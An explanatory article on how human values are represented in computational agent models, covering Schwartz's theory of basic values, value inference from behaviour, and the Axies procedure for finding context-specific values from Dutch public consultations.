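# Representing human values in computational agent models

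## What it means to give an agent values

In computer science and the social sciences, an agent is anything that takes in a situation and chooses how to act. Examples include a delivery robot, a program that negotiates for its owner, and a simulated citizen in a computer model of a town. Designers usually direct an agent by giving it a goal to reach or a score to maximise. Some researchers also store human values in the agent, such as fairness, security or sustainability, in a form that a program can read and reason with. Some of them want to build software whose behaviour stays acceptable to its users, which the field calls value alignment. Others want to simulate people who choose roughly as real people do. Both groups have to turn a word like "fairness" into something a machine can compute. How they do this limits what they can later claim, in particular whether they can quantify how well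 the agent's behaviour serves the value.

### The parts of an agent model

A *state* describes the modelled world at one moment. *Actions* are the moves open to the agent in that state. A *transition function*, T(s, a, s′) = P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A *policy* is the decision rule that picks the action. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these parts with a car trip. The states are stretches of road, the actions are the stretches the driver can turn into at the next junction, and the transitions follow the map without randomness.

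States and actions alone don't make one trip to the office better than another. Designers usually add a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent then follows the policy with the highest expected total. If the reward subtracts the time each action takes, the agent finds the quickest route. A designer could stop there, because one number is easier to maximise than several and a well-designed reward can reflect most things the designer cares about.

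A single reward number can hide the values behind a person's choices. Designers who do not trust themselves to write a reward by hand can infer one from people's behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. But many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the inferred reward generally has no link to any named value. For example, a reward learned from a commuter who takes the motorway every morning may fit every trip without showing whether she was saving fuel or avoiding traffic lights. The difference matters once she buys an electric car. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore keep a separate reward for each value and combine them afterwards, so one model can serve drivers with different priorities.

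Another reason to give an agent values is that they can be used to explain behaviour. In *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, Osman (2025) calls a system "value-aware" only if it understands a person's value system, abides by it, and explains its own and others' behaviour in terms of it. One project on value-aware systems, with a hospital in Barcelona, aims to give doctors feedback on how well their possible actions accord with four principles of medical ethics.

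A designer can misstate an explicit value as easily as a reward. There is also a psychological objection, associated with Jonathan Haidt, that people make moral judgements mainly by fast intuition and do little weighing of options against explicit values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reply that the model need only reproduce the results of human deliberation, whatever the process behind them. They present its ability to do so as a hypothesis, which they have yet to test in real settings. The objection is stronger against simulations of people than against a hospital program whose users are owed reasons for its decisions.

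### What counts as a value

Most of this work borrows its idea of a value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, reports wide agreement on five features, and traces them to earlier papers that include Schwartz and Bilsky (1987), *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*. A value is

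- a belief
- about desirable end states or ways of behaving
- that transcends specific situations,
- guides how people choose or judge behaviour, people and events,
- and has a rank in importance among the person's other values.

Schwartz notes that security and independence are values by this test, while thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. Presumably thirst fails because it is a bodily need rather than a belief, and the preference fails because it applies only to ties. Because the features are purely formal, they do not identify which values exist. Schwartz's theory of ten basic values is meant to identify them.

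Schwartz's definition of values drops ways of behaving and mentions only desirable goals. His chapter for the European Social Survey, *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), reports no conceptual or empirical support for counting ways of behaving as values. If values concern only goals, a program can judge an action by the state it leads to. But if truthful conduct matters in itself, the program must also look at the action, since a lie and an honest answer can lead to the same state. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) allows both approaches by letting designers attach conditions to actions as well as outcomes.

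The requirement that a value apply across situations causes more difficulty. According to the chapter *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists accept it and take values to be abstract motivational goals. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of present-day AI agents, starts from the same idea and puts the agents in situations where two values conflict, so that their choices reveal their priorities. Osman and d'Inverno also treat values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour, but they add that the exact meaning of a value varies with context and over time. The two positions are compatible if a value's label stays fixed while its meaning changes, but then a program cannot determine what to do from the label alone.

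### Values, goals, preferences and norms on the way to work

A commuter can drive to the office through the city centre or around it by motorway. Her *goal* is a particular state, being at the office, which she reaches when she arrives. Her *values*, say efficiency and sustainability, have no such end point, and they apply equally to how she heats her flat. Her *preference* is a ranking of her options, which this morning puts the motorway above the centre. A *norm* is a rule that a group sets for a certain kind of conduct, such as the speed limit, and it applies to her whatever she values.

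Schwartz calls values "goals", which can mislead here. He means broad aims such as security, and he treats a person's concrete projects as expressions of values in particular domains. In an agent model, the word "goal" is more useful for the concrete projects.

Norms and values also enter a model in different places. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues account for norms in the transition function, so an action that breaks a rule leads to one state if somebody detects and punishes it, and to another if nobody does. They use values to judge the resulting trip. Osman describes a similar division for whole groups, in which norms govern behaviour and values are the standard for judging the resulting states. For instance, a change in pay rules serves gender equality to the extent that the pay gap narrows afterwards.

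A choice usually involves several values. In an example from Schwartz, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation, and the trade-off among these values guides the churchgoer. The commuter's trade-off is simpler. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues quantify a similar one by scoring efficiency by travel time and sustainability by fuel consumption, with scores nearer zero being better for both.

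| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, with efficiency counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability, so each route's total is double its efficiency score plus its sustainability score. The motorway scores higher even though it is less efficient, because its fuel saving outweighs a small delay.

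### Four questions inside one choice

That result depends on four separate decisions: which values count, what each means in observable terms (time and fuel), how important each is (two to one), and how they combine into a choice (a weighted sum). These decisions are easy to conflate because a single ranking of two routes reflects all four.

The list of values, their importance and the way they are combined can each change the outcome while the other two stay the same. If support for local shops is added to the list, she may choose the centre. If the importance of efficiency rises to three to one, the totals become −7.4 for the centre and −7.5 for the motorway, so she drives through town. If the values keep their original importance but the more important one decides and the other only breaks ties, she again drives through town, because the centre is quicker. An observer who sees her car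 in the centre cannot tell which of these changes was made.

The question of what a value means is the easiest to overlook. Osman and d'Inverno encountered it with uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A mutual-aid community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, so nobody could keep asking for help without offering it. A community that supported older people rejected this definition because its older members mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. This community understood fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers. The two groups could consider fairness equally important and still disagree about a member who asks for help every week and never offers it.

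Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, assume that members of a society by and large agree on what its values mean but differ over how important they are. The assumption is convenient because two people's priorities for "fairness" can't be compared if they mean different things by the word. It can be tested by asking each person which of two options serves a value better and counting how often the common definition gives the same answer. In their 2026 paper on individual agents, the same researchers say such agreement is plausible in medicine but concede that it may be lacking for fairness. Agreement looks no more likely for equality. Osman notes that income inequality alone has many formulas, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index.

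### Inferring values from people

Designers who would rather not answer these questions themselves can try to get the answers from the people concerned. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this value inference and divide it into three steps:

1. *Identification* finds the values relevant to a decision.
2. *Estimation* works out how each person prioritises them.
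3. *Aggregation* turns the individual priorities into priorities for the society.

They start from behaviour, which they take to include the reasons people give as well as the choices people make. They argue that questionnaires alone often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do.

Identification is difficult because general lists of values, meant for all cultures and situations, are too generic for a concrete policy. Liscio and colleagues prefer context-specific values, which are defined within the one context they apply to. These are more relevant, but they don't meet Schwartz's requirement that a value transcend situations. Estimation must account for shifting priorities, since someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. Aggregation requires an ethical choice between methods. A utilitarian method stays closest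 to the majority, while an egalitarian one minimises the distance between the consensus and the person furthest from it. If people cluster around several positions, a single consensus may not represent anyone.

To show how errors surface, Liscio and colleagues imagine an online consultation on COVID-19 rules in which the estimated value system of one participant, Amber, differs noticeably from the society's. The list of values may leave out what she cares about, or the program may have inferred her values incorrectly from her behaviour. She may also dispute that she differs from the society, in which case the analysts have to re-examine the aggregation. They propose that a software agent work through these possibilities with her, for instance by asking why she voted for a measure, because people's priorities are often implicit and behavioural data alone will not reveal them.

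Amber's program could also define a value differently from how she does. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that value inference does not cover learning what the values mean. Suppose the program counts every vote to close schools as a vote for safety, while Amber's idea of safety includes children who are not safe at home. More data on her votes would not fix this, even if it could be classed as misread behaviour. The program could carry out all three steps correctly using its own definition and still misdescribe her.

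Each step presupposes some representation of values. Identification produces a list of values, either as bare labels or as labels with definitions. Estimation needs a format for the priorities it looks for, and the literature disagrees about that format. According to Liscio and colleagues, a value system is usually a ranking of values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead define it as a weak order over the options, that is, a ranking of all options that permits ties. The two definitions are not interchangeable, since an agent that ranks efficiency above sustainability could still prefer either route to the office. It helps to reserve the term *value system* for the priorities that an agent or group gives to its values and uses to judge options as a whole, and to treat the ranking of options as a result of those priorities. Aggregation compares the value systems of different people, which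 makes sense only if they share a format, a list of values and the same meaning for each value on it.

### What a program needs, and what a measurement needs

Osman observes that AI research has mostly specified values by labels such as "fairness", without any formal account of what they mean. A program that stores only "fairness: very important" cannot choose between two options. It needs a *grounding*, a rule for determining from observable facts how well an option, action or state serves each value. It also needs the importance of each value and a way of combining them. If the consequences of the options aren't given, it needs a transition function good enough to predict them. Osman and d'Inverno consider whether the checkable conditions used for grounding could replace abstract words such as "fairness" altogether. They keep the words because a new community needs them to argue about what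 the conditions should be.

Choosing between options requires only their order, but measuring how well each one aligns with a value system requires more. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues count two scoring functions as equivalent whenever they rank all the options alike, so scores of 0 for the centre and 1 for the motorway would represent the driver's value system as well as −5.6 and −5.4 do. Neither pair can show whether the motorway is slightly or vastly better aligned with it. They also warn that the order can depend on the units. If travel time is scored in units half as large and the weights stay at two to one, the totals become −9.2 for the centre and −9.6 for the motorway, which reverses the choice. Anyone who reports a degree of alignment therefore needs a reason to treat the size of the numbers as meaningful, as well as their order. They also have to state whose priorities and whose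 understanding of the values they used, because the same month of requests on uHelp could count as fair in one community and unfair in the other.

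## Starting from a general list: Schwartz's theory of basic values

A designer who needs a list of values can write one, develop one with the people the agent will serve, or take one from psychology. Many use Schwartz's ten basic values, which come with definitions, decades of survey data and a theory of how the values relate to each other.

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, derives the ten from three requirements of human life: people's needs as biological organisms, the demands of coordinating with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, is on the list because people cannot deal with each other smoothly, or keep a group going, unless they restrain impulses that would hurt others. The ten values, in the order in which the theory arranges them, are:

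| Value | Defining goal | Higher-order group | Counterparts in the later list of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement | Achievement |
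| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation | Personal; societal; face |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation | Rules; interpersonal; humility |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation | Tradition |
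| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence | Dependability; caring |
| Universalism | Tolerance and concern for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The order is circular, so universalism is also next to self-direction. Neighbouring values have similar motivations. For example, the same actions can often serve both achievement and power, since success tends to raise a person's status. Values on opposite sides of the circle tend to conflict. Stimulation conflicts with tradition because seeking novelty undermines old customs, and achievement can conflict with benevolence because working for one's own success can get in the way of helping others.

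Schwartz summarizes these conflicts in two dimensions: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience both of these broad conflicts, and that conflicts between specific values, such as power and universalism, are nearly universal.

### From ten values to 19

Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, and has said from the start that his division of it is arbitrary. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided it more finely. They looked for subtypes in the definitions of the ten values and checked them against earlier survey data. Self-direction split into independence of thought and independence of action, while the three parts of stimulation stayed together. They also added two values that had no place of their own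 among the ten. *Face* means protecting one's public image, and lies between power and security. *Humility* had been implicit in the questions about tradition, although the definition of tradition did not mention it.

The finer list can explain some attitudes better than the shorter one. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, people who valued societal security more were more likely to think that immigration has negative consequences, while the importance they gave to personal security did not predict this view. A simulation of voters that stored a single "security" value could not represent this difference.

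The number of labels also affects an agent that adds up scores. If all ten values have equal weight, universalism and hedonism each carry 10% of the total. If the designer switches to 19 equally weighted values, the three parts of universalism together carry about 16% and hedonism about 5%. The agent's choices would shift towards universalism even though nobody had decided it was more important.

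### The evidence for the circle

Researchers test the circle with surveys in which people report how important various values are to them. They then use multidimensional scaling to place the survey items on a flat map. Two items lie close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. If the theory is right, the items for each value should form their own region, and the regions should follow the predicted order around the centre. Schwartz reports support for the structure in samples from 67 nations, and his *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries.

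Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. They recruited whoever was easy to reach, and 3,909 of the participants were university students, so the samples do not represent their countries. The survey had 57 items, three for each value. Before drawing the maps, they dropped nine items that worked poorly and reassigned one, which probably made the maps fit the theory better. The mapping program also started from the predicted circle, though a standard alternative start gave very similar maps.

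The data supported the broad structure better than the details. The four higher-order groups appeared in all 15 samples, with none of the 19 values in the wrong group, and in 80% of the samples at least 17 of the 19 values formed distinct regions. But benevolence and universalism had swapped places in every sample, though in three the tolerance part of universalism stayed next to self-direction. They had also swapped in about half the samples from one earlier questionnaire. A designer who programs the exact order into an agent therefore has to decide whether to put self-direction beside universalism (concern for everyone) or benevolence (care for people close to oneself). Schwartz and colleagues also warn that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so two values drawn opposite each other may not be the pair in sharpest conflict.

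The pattern is weak in some countries. In European Social Survey data from 33 countries, the axis that separates growth values, such as universalism, from protective values, such as security, accounted for 22% of the variation in answers in Austria in 2002, but less than 5% in samples from Romania, Turkey, Ukraine, Hungary and Slovakia. A modeller simulating a Romanian town would need to check local data before assuming that its residents trade off growth against protection as Austrians do.

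Schwartz accepts that no test can settle whether the list is complete. Researchers in 18 countries added survey items for values they thought might be missing. Each new item correlated as expected with one of the existing ten values, so no additional basic value emerged. The theory had placed health under security, but Schwartz and colleagues found that the health item lay far from security in 45% of 255 earlier samples. They suggest that health is a further value whose meaning varies between cultures. A hospital program that treated health as part of security could misrepresent what many of its patients value.

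### Borrowing the labels, or the circle as well

A designer can take only the labels of the ten values from the theory. The program then scores options on each value and treats the values as unrelated, so any combination of priorities is possible. With six levels of importance per value, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible profiles.

The circle makes some of these profiles far more plausible than others. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* distinguishes a person's value hierarchy, or how important each value is to her, from the value structure, the circle that people are supposed to share. A designer who trusts the structure can use it to generate believable hierarchies. For example, a simulated resident might care most about universalism, with the importance of her other values dropping by one level with each step around the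 circle in either direction.

| Steps from universalism | Values | Resident A | Resident B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Universalism | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | Self-direction, benevolence | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Stimulation, tradition | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Hedonism, conformity | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Achievement, security | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Power | 1 | 6 |

Resident A follows the rule exactly. Resident B differs only in considering power as important as universalism. A program that uses only the value labels accepts both residents. According to Schwartz's circle, B is unlikely, because B gives full importance to two opposed values but little to achievement and security, which are next to power on the circle.

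Applied strictly, the rule would leave only ten of the 60 million profiles, one for each possible top value, which is far too few for a realistic population. The designer could instead use the rule to set initial priorities and then add random variation, or to flag profiles like B's for review. Deleting such profiles would be a mistake if they belong to people whose priorities are shifting. The title of *Value incoherence precedes value change*, a study of children and adolescents in several cultures, suggests that incoherent priorities come before a change in values.

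Designers can also use the circle to check a finished simulation. Schwartz expects an attitude's correlations with the ten values to fall steadily in both directions around the circle, from the most positively correlated value to the least. Among more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, for instance, support for the freedom of gay men and lesbians to live as they wish correlated positively with universalism and hedonism and negatively with conformity and tradition. If these correlations rose and fell irregularly around the circle in a simulated population, the designer would have reason to question how the agents form their attitudes.

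A constraint on priorities is different from a constraint on actions. In *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) define two values as conflicting for a particular action in a particular state if the action promotes one and sets back the other. For example, buying a flimsy table for $100 rather than a sturdy one for $200 promotes frugality at the expense of quality. If the shop halves the price of the sturdy table, buying it promotes both values.

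Chhogyal and colleagues call two values *inherently conflicting* only if every action, in every state, either promotes one and demotes the other or leaves both unchanged. They prove that if two values both conflict inherently with a third, those two always rise and fall together, and they argue that such a pair is one value. In Schwartz's list, this means power cannot conflict inherently with both universalism and benevolence unless those two are the same value. The oppositions on the circle can therefore only be tendencies. A program that rejected every action serving two opposed values would rule out a rich donor's gift of a hospital wing that bears her name, which serves both power and benevolence.

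Imposing the circle makes more sense for simulated people than for software that assists people. The surveys describe how human priorities relate to one another. If a hospital's doctors decide which priorities their program should have, they need not choose a profile that an average person would hold.

### Other general lists

Milton Rokeach's 1970s survey contains 18 terminal values, which are end states people want to reach, and 18 instrumental values, which are ways of behaving that help them get there. Respondents rank each set separately. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* recounts critics' objection that some items, such as happiness and inner harmony, are emotional states rather than broad goals. Schwartz and Bilsky nevertheless used the survey as the starting point for their own theory. Rokeach's list is a sensible choice for a designer who wants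 to represent conduct separately from outcomes, or whose data come from a survey that used it.

Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt helped to develop, traces moral judgements to a few intuitive concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It suits an agent that has to predict what people will condemn, but it barely addresses pleasure, novelty or personal success, which a simulated resident needs to guide most of her day. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) chose Schwartz's theory over Moral Foundations Theory to classify research on AI and human values. They chose it because it applies across cultures, covers individuals as well as groups, and was already common in language-processing research.

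Value sensitive design is a method for building technology around the values of everyone it affects, including people who never use it. Batya Friedman and her colleagues, who developed the method, list values that often matter in technology, such as privacy, trust, informed consent and accountability. Designers use this list when writing product requirements. It is not meant to cover all human motivation, and its values are not arranged in a circle like Schwartz's.

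### Too abstract to act on

In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) call Schwartz's theory a good starting point but consider its values too abstract to link directly to behaviour. Their example is a factory that pollutes the countryside and brings jobs. One person defends it as good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution harms the community. Both argue from self-transcendence, so storing only the importance of self-transcendence would not be enough for a program to choose a side.

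The list of 19 values helps a little, because it separates protecting nature from caring for one's own group. A program could then represent the two people as weighting these values differently. It would still need a grounding for each value, which a designer can add without changing the list. The alternative is to start from context-specific values, and researchers have compared the two kinds of list experimentally.

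### Concerns specific to AI

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, argue that Schwartz's list suits the study of societies better than the study of AI systems. They say the theory does not explicitly cover information seeking or the accountability of technology, and that its values do not translate into things a system can do. They studied which values appear in the collections of preferred and rejected chatbot answers that developers use to train language models. They built their own list of seven categories from 120 academic articles and applied it to 6,501 items from one collection. Information seeking accounted for 37% of the items, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, and justice and rights for 3%.

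On these figures, about two thirds of the material falls into categories that Schwartz's list does not name. But one of Obi and colleagues' examples of information seeking is a user who asks where to get a flu vaccination. By Schwartz's definition, the value here is presumably health or safety, and the information is a means to it. Much of what they counted may therefore be what people use chatbots for, rather than what they consider important in life. A developer auditing training data may well need to know that, but it is weak evidence of a gap in a list of basic values. Their list also has the problem of cultural reach, since they acknowledge that it is mainly Western.

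Shen and colleagues extended Schwartz's list. They collected the values studied in 411 papers on aligning AI with people and placed them under his ten values where they could. They put privacy under self-direction, fairness under universalism, and accountability under benevolence. Obi and colleagues find accountability missing from Schwartz, so the number of gaps in the list seems to depend on how generously one reads its definitions. Shen and colleagues then added a fifth higher-order group for what people want from AI tools. It contains usability and human-likeness, and they put transparency and autonomy under human-likeness.

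Starting from a general list also let them see what the field had neglected. None of the papers they reviewed examined loyalty or protecting the environment, so a list drawn only from those papers would have left both out. The two added values come from the research literature, not from surveys of what people consider important, so the evidence for the circle does not extend to them. Usability also fits poorly with the requirement that a value transcend situations, because it applies only to tools. A designer can safely add it as a label but has no basis for saying which of Schwartz's ten values it should conflict with.

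### From populations to one person

The maps behind the circle rest mostly on correlations across people. People who care more than others about power tend to care less than others about universalism, but this does not imply that any one of them feels a conflict between the two. This matters to agent designers because an agent usually represents a single person, and a pattern across a population could arise even if many individuals did not share it.

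Researchers have tested this by placing people and values on the same map, with each person closest to the values she rates highest. In five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, the values again formed a circle, largely in the predicted order, and the map represented most individuals well. This result answers the objection for a simulated crowd, where a minority of agents who fit the map poorly does little harm, but it is less reassuring for an assistant with one user, who may belong to that minority.

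National averages cannot replace asking individuals about their values. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* reports that individuals differ substantially in their priorities, while the averages of most social groups follow a similar order. A designer who gave every simulated resident the country's average profile would remove most of the disagreement that the simulation was meant to study.

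## Finding the values of a particular context with annotators and language processing

Knowing that residents care about universalism does little to help a council choose an energy policy. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026), guidelines for AI are often too abstract in the same way, which leaves developers to interpret them. A designer who wants values more specific to the decision can collect what people have written about it and build a list of values from those texts.

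Axies is a procedure for finding the values relevant to a particular context (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021). A language-processing program selects people's opinions for a small group of annotators, who read them and name the values they see behind them. The result is a list of context-specific values, each with a name, some keywords and a "defining goal", a sentence about what a person who holds the value wants.

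The case for giving a context its own list of values is stronger when the context raises concerns that a general list doesn't name, such as energy independence or the preservation of a landscape. It is weaker when a general value only needs to be interpreted locally. *A Collaborative Platform for Identifying Context-Specific Values* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the Axies software, gives the example of a program that plans safe journeys. During a pandemic the program should choose the car, which avoids crowds, and at other times public transport, which has fewer accidents. But it could do this with a single value, safety, grounded differently in each situation.

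### From opinions to a list

Axies needs a collection of opinions that reveal values, openly or by implication. Liscio and colleagues took these opinions from online consultations in which the organisers describe a fixed set of policy options and their effects. Participants recommend a combination of options that respects the government's constraints, and can explain their choices. One participant, who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again, wrote that loneliness and isolation were a bigger killer than the coronavirus. An annotator could name the value "mental health" after reading this comment, although it does not contain the phrase.

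In the first phase, called exploration, each annotator works alone. After reading an opinion, she can add a value with keywords or revise one she added earlier. When she names a value, the program suggests the five words closest in meaning to the name as keywords.

Nobody can read tens of thousands of opinions in this way, so the program tries to show each annotator a small and varied selection. It uses a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn every opinion into a vector of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The program also computes a vector for each value *v*, from its name *n* and its keywords *k*:

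M(v) = (M(n) + Σ M(k)) / ‖M(n) + Σ M(k)‖

It adds the vectors of the name and the keywords and scales the sum to length one. The distance between two vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so the distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

The program selects opinions by farthest-first traversal. It picks the very first opinion at random. After that, it scores each unread opinion by its distance from the nearest opinion that anyone in the group has seen or value that this annotator has named. It shows her the opinion with the highest score and then updates the scores.

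Suppose each vector had only two numbers, so that every opinion was a direction on a sheet of paper. The program has just shown opinion A, a request for visits to nursing homes, which lies at 0°.

| Unread opinion | Direction | Score after A | Score after A and D | Score after A and D, with the value "social contact" at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: nursing-home residents are lonely | 10° | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
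| C: let friends meet again | 40° | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| D: shops are going bankrupt | 90° | 1.00 | – | – |
| E: people are losing their jobs | 70° | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The program shows D next because it is farthest from A. E is close to D, so E's score falls from 0.66 to 0.06, and the program shows C third. If the annotator had named the value "social contact" in response to A, D would still have come second, but C would have counted as covered, and she would have read E before C.

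The rule does not take into account how many people share an opinion. A thousand near-identical comments about loneliness have almost the same vector, so once an annotator has read one of them, the rest drop to the bottom of the queue. This is sensible for finding out which values occur, but the resulting list does not show how common or important they are. The rule also favours unusual comments, which could include one that a translation program has garbled. And it relies on the vectors to detect differences in values. If one person wants friends to meet because young people are depressed, and another because cafés need customers, their comments may have similar vectors.

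An annotator stops when several new opinions in a row have added nothing to her list of values. A chart of her recent actions helps her decide when to stop. She can also ask for unread opinions close to a value on the list, to make its definition more precise.

In the second phase, consolidation, the group pools its lists. Three lists of 11 values contain 528 possible pairs, so the program first suggests the two values whose vectors are most similar. The annotators who wrote them explain what they meant, and can look up the opinions that prompted them. The group then merges the two values, rewords them to make the difference clearer, or leaves them unchanged. The annotators often left the suggested pair unchanged, and sometimes picked pairs by hand. Liscio and colleagues suspect that the keywords distort the similarity scores.

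Finally, the group checks each value against Schwartz's features of a value, except the requirement that it transcend situations, and writes the goals that define it. For "economic prosperity", the goal is being able to pay for what you need. This goal would still need a grounding, such as a rule about household income and prices.

### What two groups found

Liscio and colleagues tried Axies on two Dutch consultations from spring 2020. The first asked people across the country which Covid-19 restrictions the government should lift and produced 59,461 usable opinions. The second asked residents of the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân about the move to renewable energy and produced 3,221. A program translated the opinions into English because some annotators did not read Dutch fluently.

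The six annotators were four graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers who all worked on topics related to values. They formed two groups of three, each with two computer scientists and one person with a background in technology and policy. Both groups worked on both contexts. Exploration took each annotator a little over an hour on average and produced about 11 values for Covid-19 and 13 for energy. Consolidation took each group another 105 to 120 minutes per context.

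| Context | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being | Acceptance of misbehaviour, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
| Energy | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organisational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

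Three hours per person is little work for a list that a council might use for years, but it meant that the annotators saw very little of the larger collection. Even at ten seconds per opinion, three people could read only about 1,250 opinions in 69 minutes each, or 2% of the Covid-19 comments. At the same speed, they could have read more than a third of the energy comments. The Covid-19 lists therefore depend much more on the selection rule.

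### Against Schwartz's ten values

*What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio and colleagues, 2022) compared these lists with a general one, Schwartz's ten values, which the 2021 paper had not done.

They first asked two policy experts whether knowing citizens' preferences about each value would help a policy maker in each context. The experts were graduate students with a background in technology and policy. They saw the values from all the lists in random order and rated them from 1 to 5. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 at first and 0.74 after they discussed their differences and rated the values again.

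The researchers then tested the lists with 72 paid workers from the online platform Prolific, after excluding 43 others who failed attention checks. Each worker rated how clear the values in one list were and how easy it was to tell pairs of them apart, then assigned values from that list to 20 to 30 opinions. There were 100 opinions per context, and three workers with the same list judged each one.

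The table shows which list did better on each measure, along with the Cliff's delta for each comparison. For ratings, Cliff's delta is the chance that a random rating from the better list is higher than a random one from the other list, minus the chance that it is lower. It is 0 when neither list tends to score higher and 1 when every rating from the better list is higher than every rating from the other.

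| Measure | Covid-19 lists and Schwartz's | Energy lists and Schwartz's |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to a policy maker | Covid-19 lists, 0.66 | Energy lists, 0.92 |
| Clarity | No significant difference | Schwartz's list, 0.74 |
| Ease of telling values apart | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Values assigned per opinion | Covid-19 lists, 0.43 | Energy lists, 0.36 |
| Agreement between workers | Covid-19 lists, 0.43 | Energy lists, 0.39 |

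The first row gives the clearest result, especially for energy, where Schwartz's values were no more useful than values from the Covid-19 lists. General values did better for the pandemic, which touched most parts of life, than for energy, and the advantage of the Covid-19 lists only just reached statistical significance. This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that designers gain more from building their own list when the decision is narrower.

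The ratings of individual values are less dependable. The same two experts had already rated the Axies values for the 2021 paper, where "care" and "representation" scored below 3 in their own contexts. In the 2022 round, the low-rated values were "control", "representation", "technological innovation" and "equal opportunities". A designer who removed every low-rated value would have had a different list after each round.

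Schwartz's values were clearer than the energy values, and Liscio and colleagues attribute this to decades of refinement. The least clear energy value was "distrust". Its defining goal is that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems, which few readers would guess from the name. A designer can fix this with a better name. About four fifths of the Axies values had an average clarity of at least 4 out of 5.

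Workers also had some trouble telling values apart on every list. The average rating was below 3 for 11% of pairs on Schwartz's list, 14% on the Covid-19 lists and 23% on the energy lists. "Conformity" and "tradition", which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, scored 1.67, while the opposed values "self-direction" and "conformity" scored 5, as expected from his circle.

### Why agreement was low

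Agreement between workers matters because an agent cannot learn what people value from labels that depend on who assigned them. Liscio and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when workers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement on Schwartz's values was poor on average, and only two of the ten reached the level conventionally called fair. Many of the Axies values reached that level and a few did much better, but overall agreement was low for every list. The workers had no training, and they used some values so rarely that the figures for those values mean little.

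Annotators agree more on Schwartz's values when the task is easier. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), 12 people labelled 1,000 short Russian texts with his ten values, choosing only the most prominent value in each text. They had a guide with definitions and examples. Two people chose the same value for 62% of the texts (kappa = 0.58). The texts were probably easier to label than real comments, since two language models had already agreed on a label for each. Still, some of the poor agreement in the Dutch study must come from the task rather than from the list.

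The keywords may also have raised agreement on the Axies lists. Workers saw each value with its keywords, and the annotators had chosen the Axies keywords while reading comments from the same consultation. A worker who read "loneliness" in a comment could match it to the keyword "loneliness" under "mental health" without thinking much about values. A fairer test would give Schwartz's values keywords from the consultation as well. If agreement then rose to the same level, a designer could keep the general list and adapt only its vocabulary.

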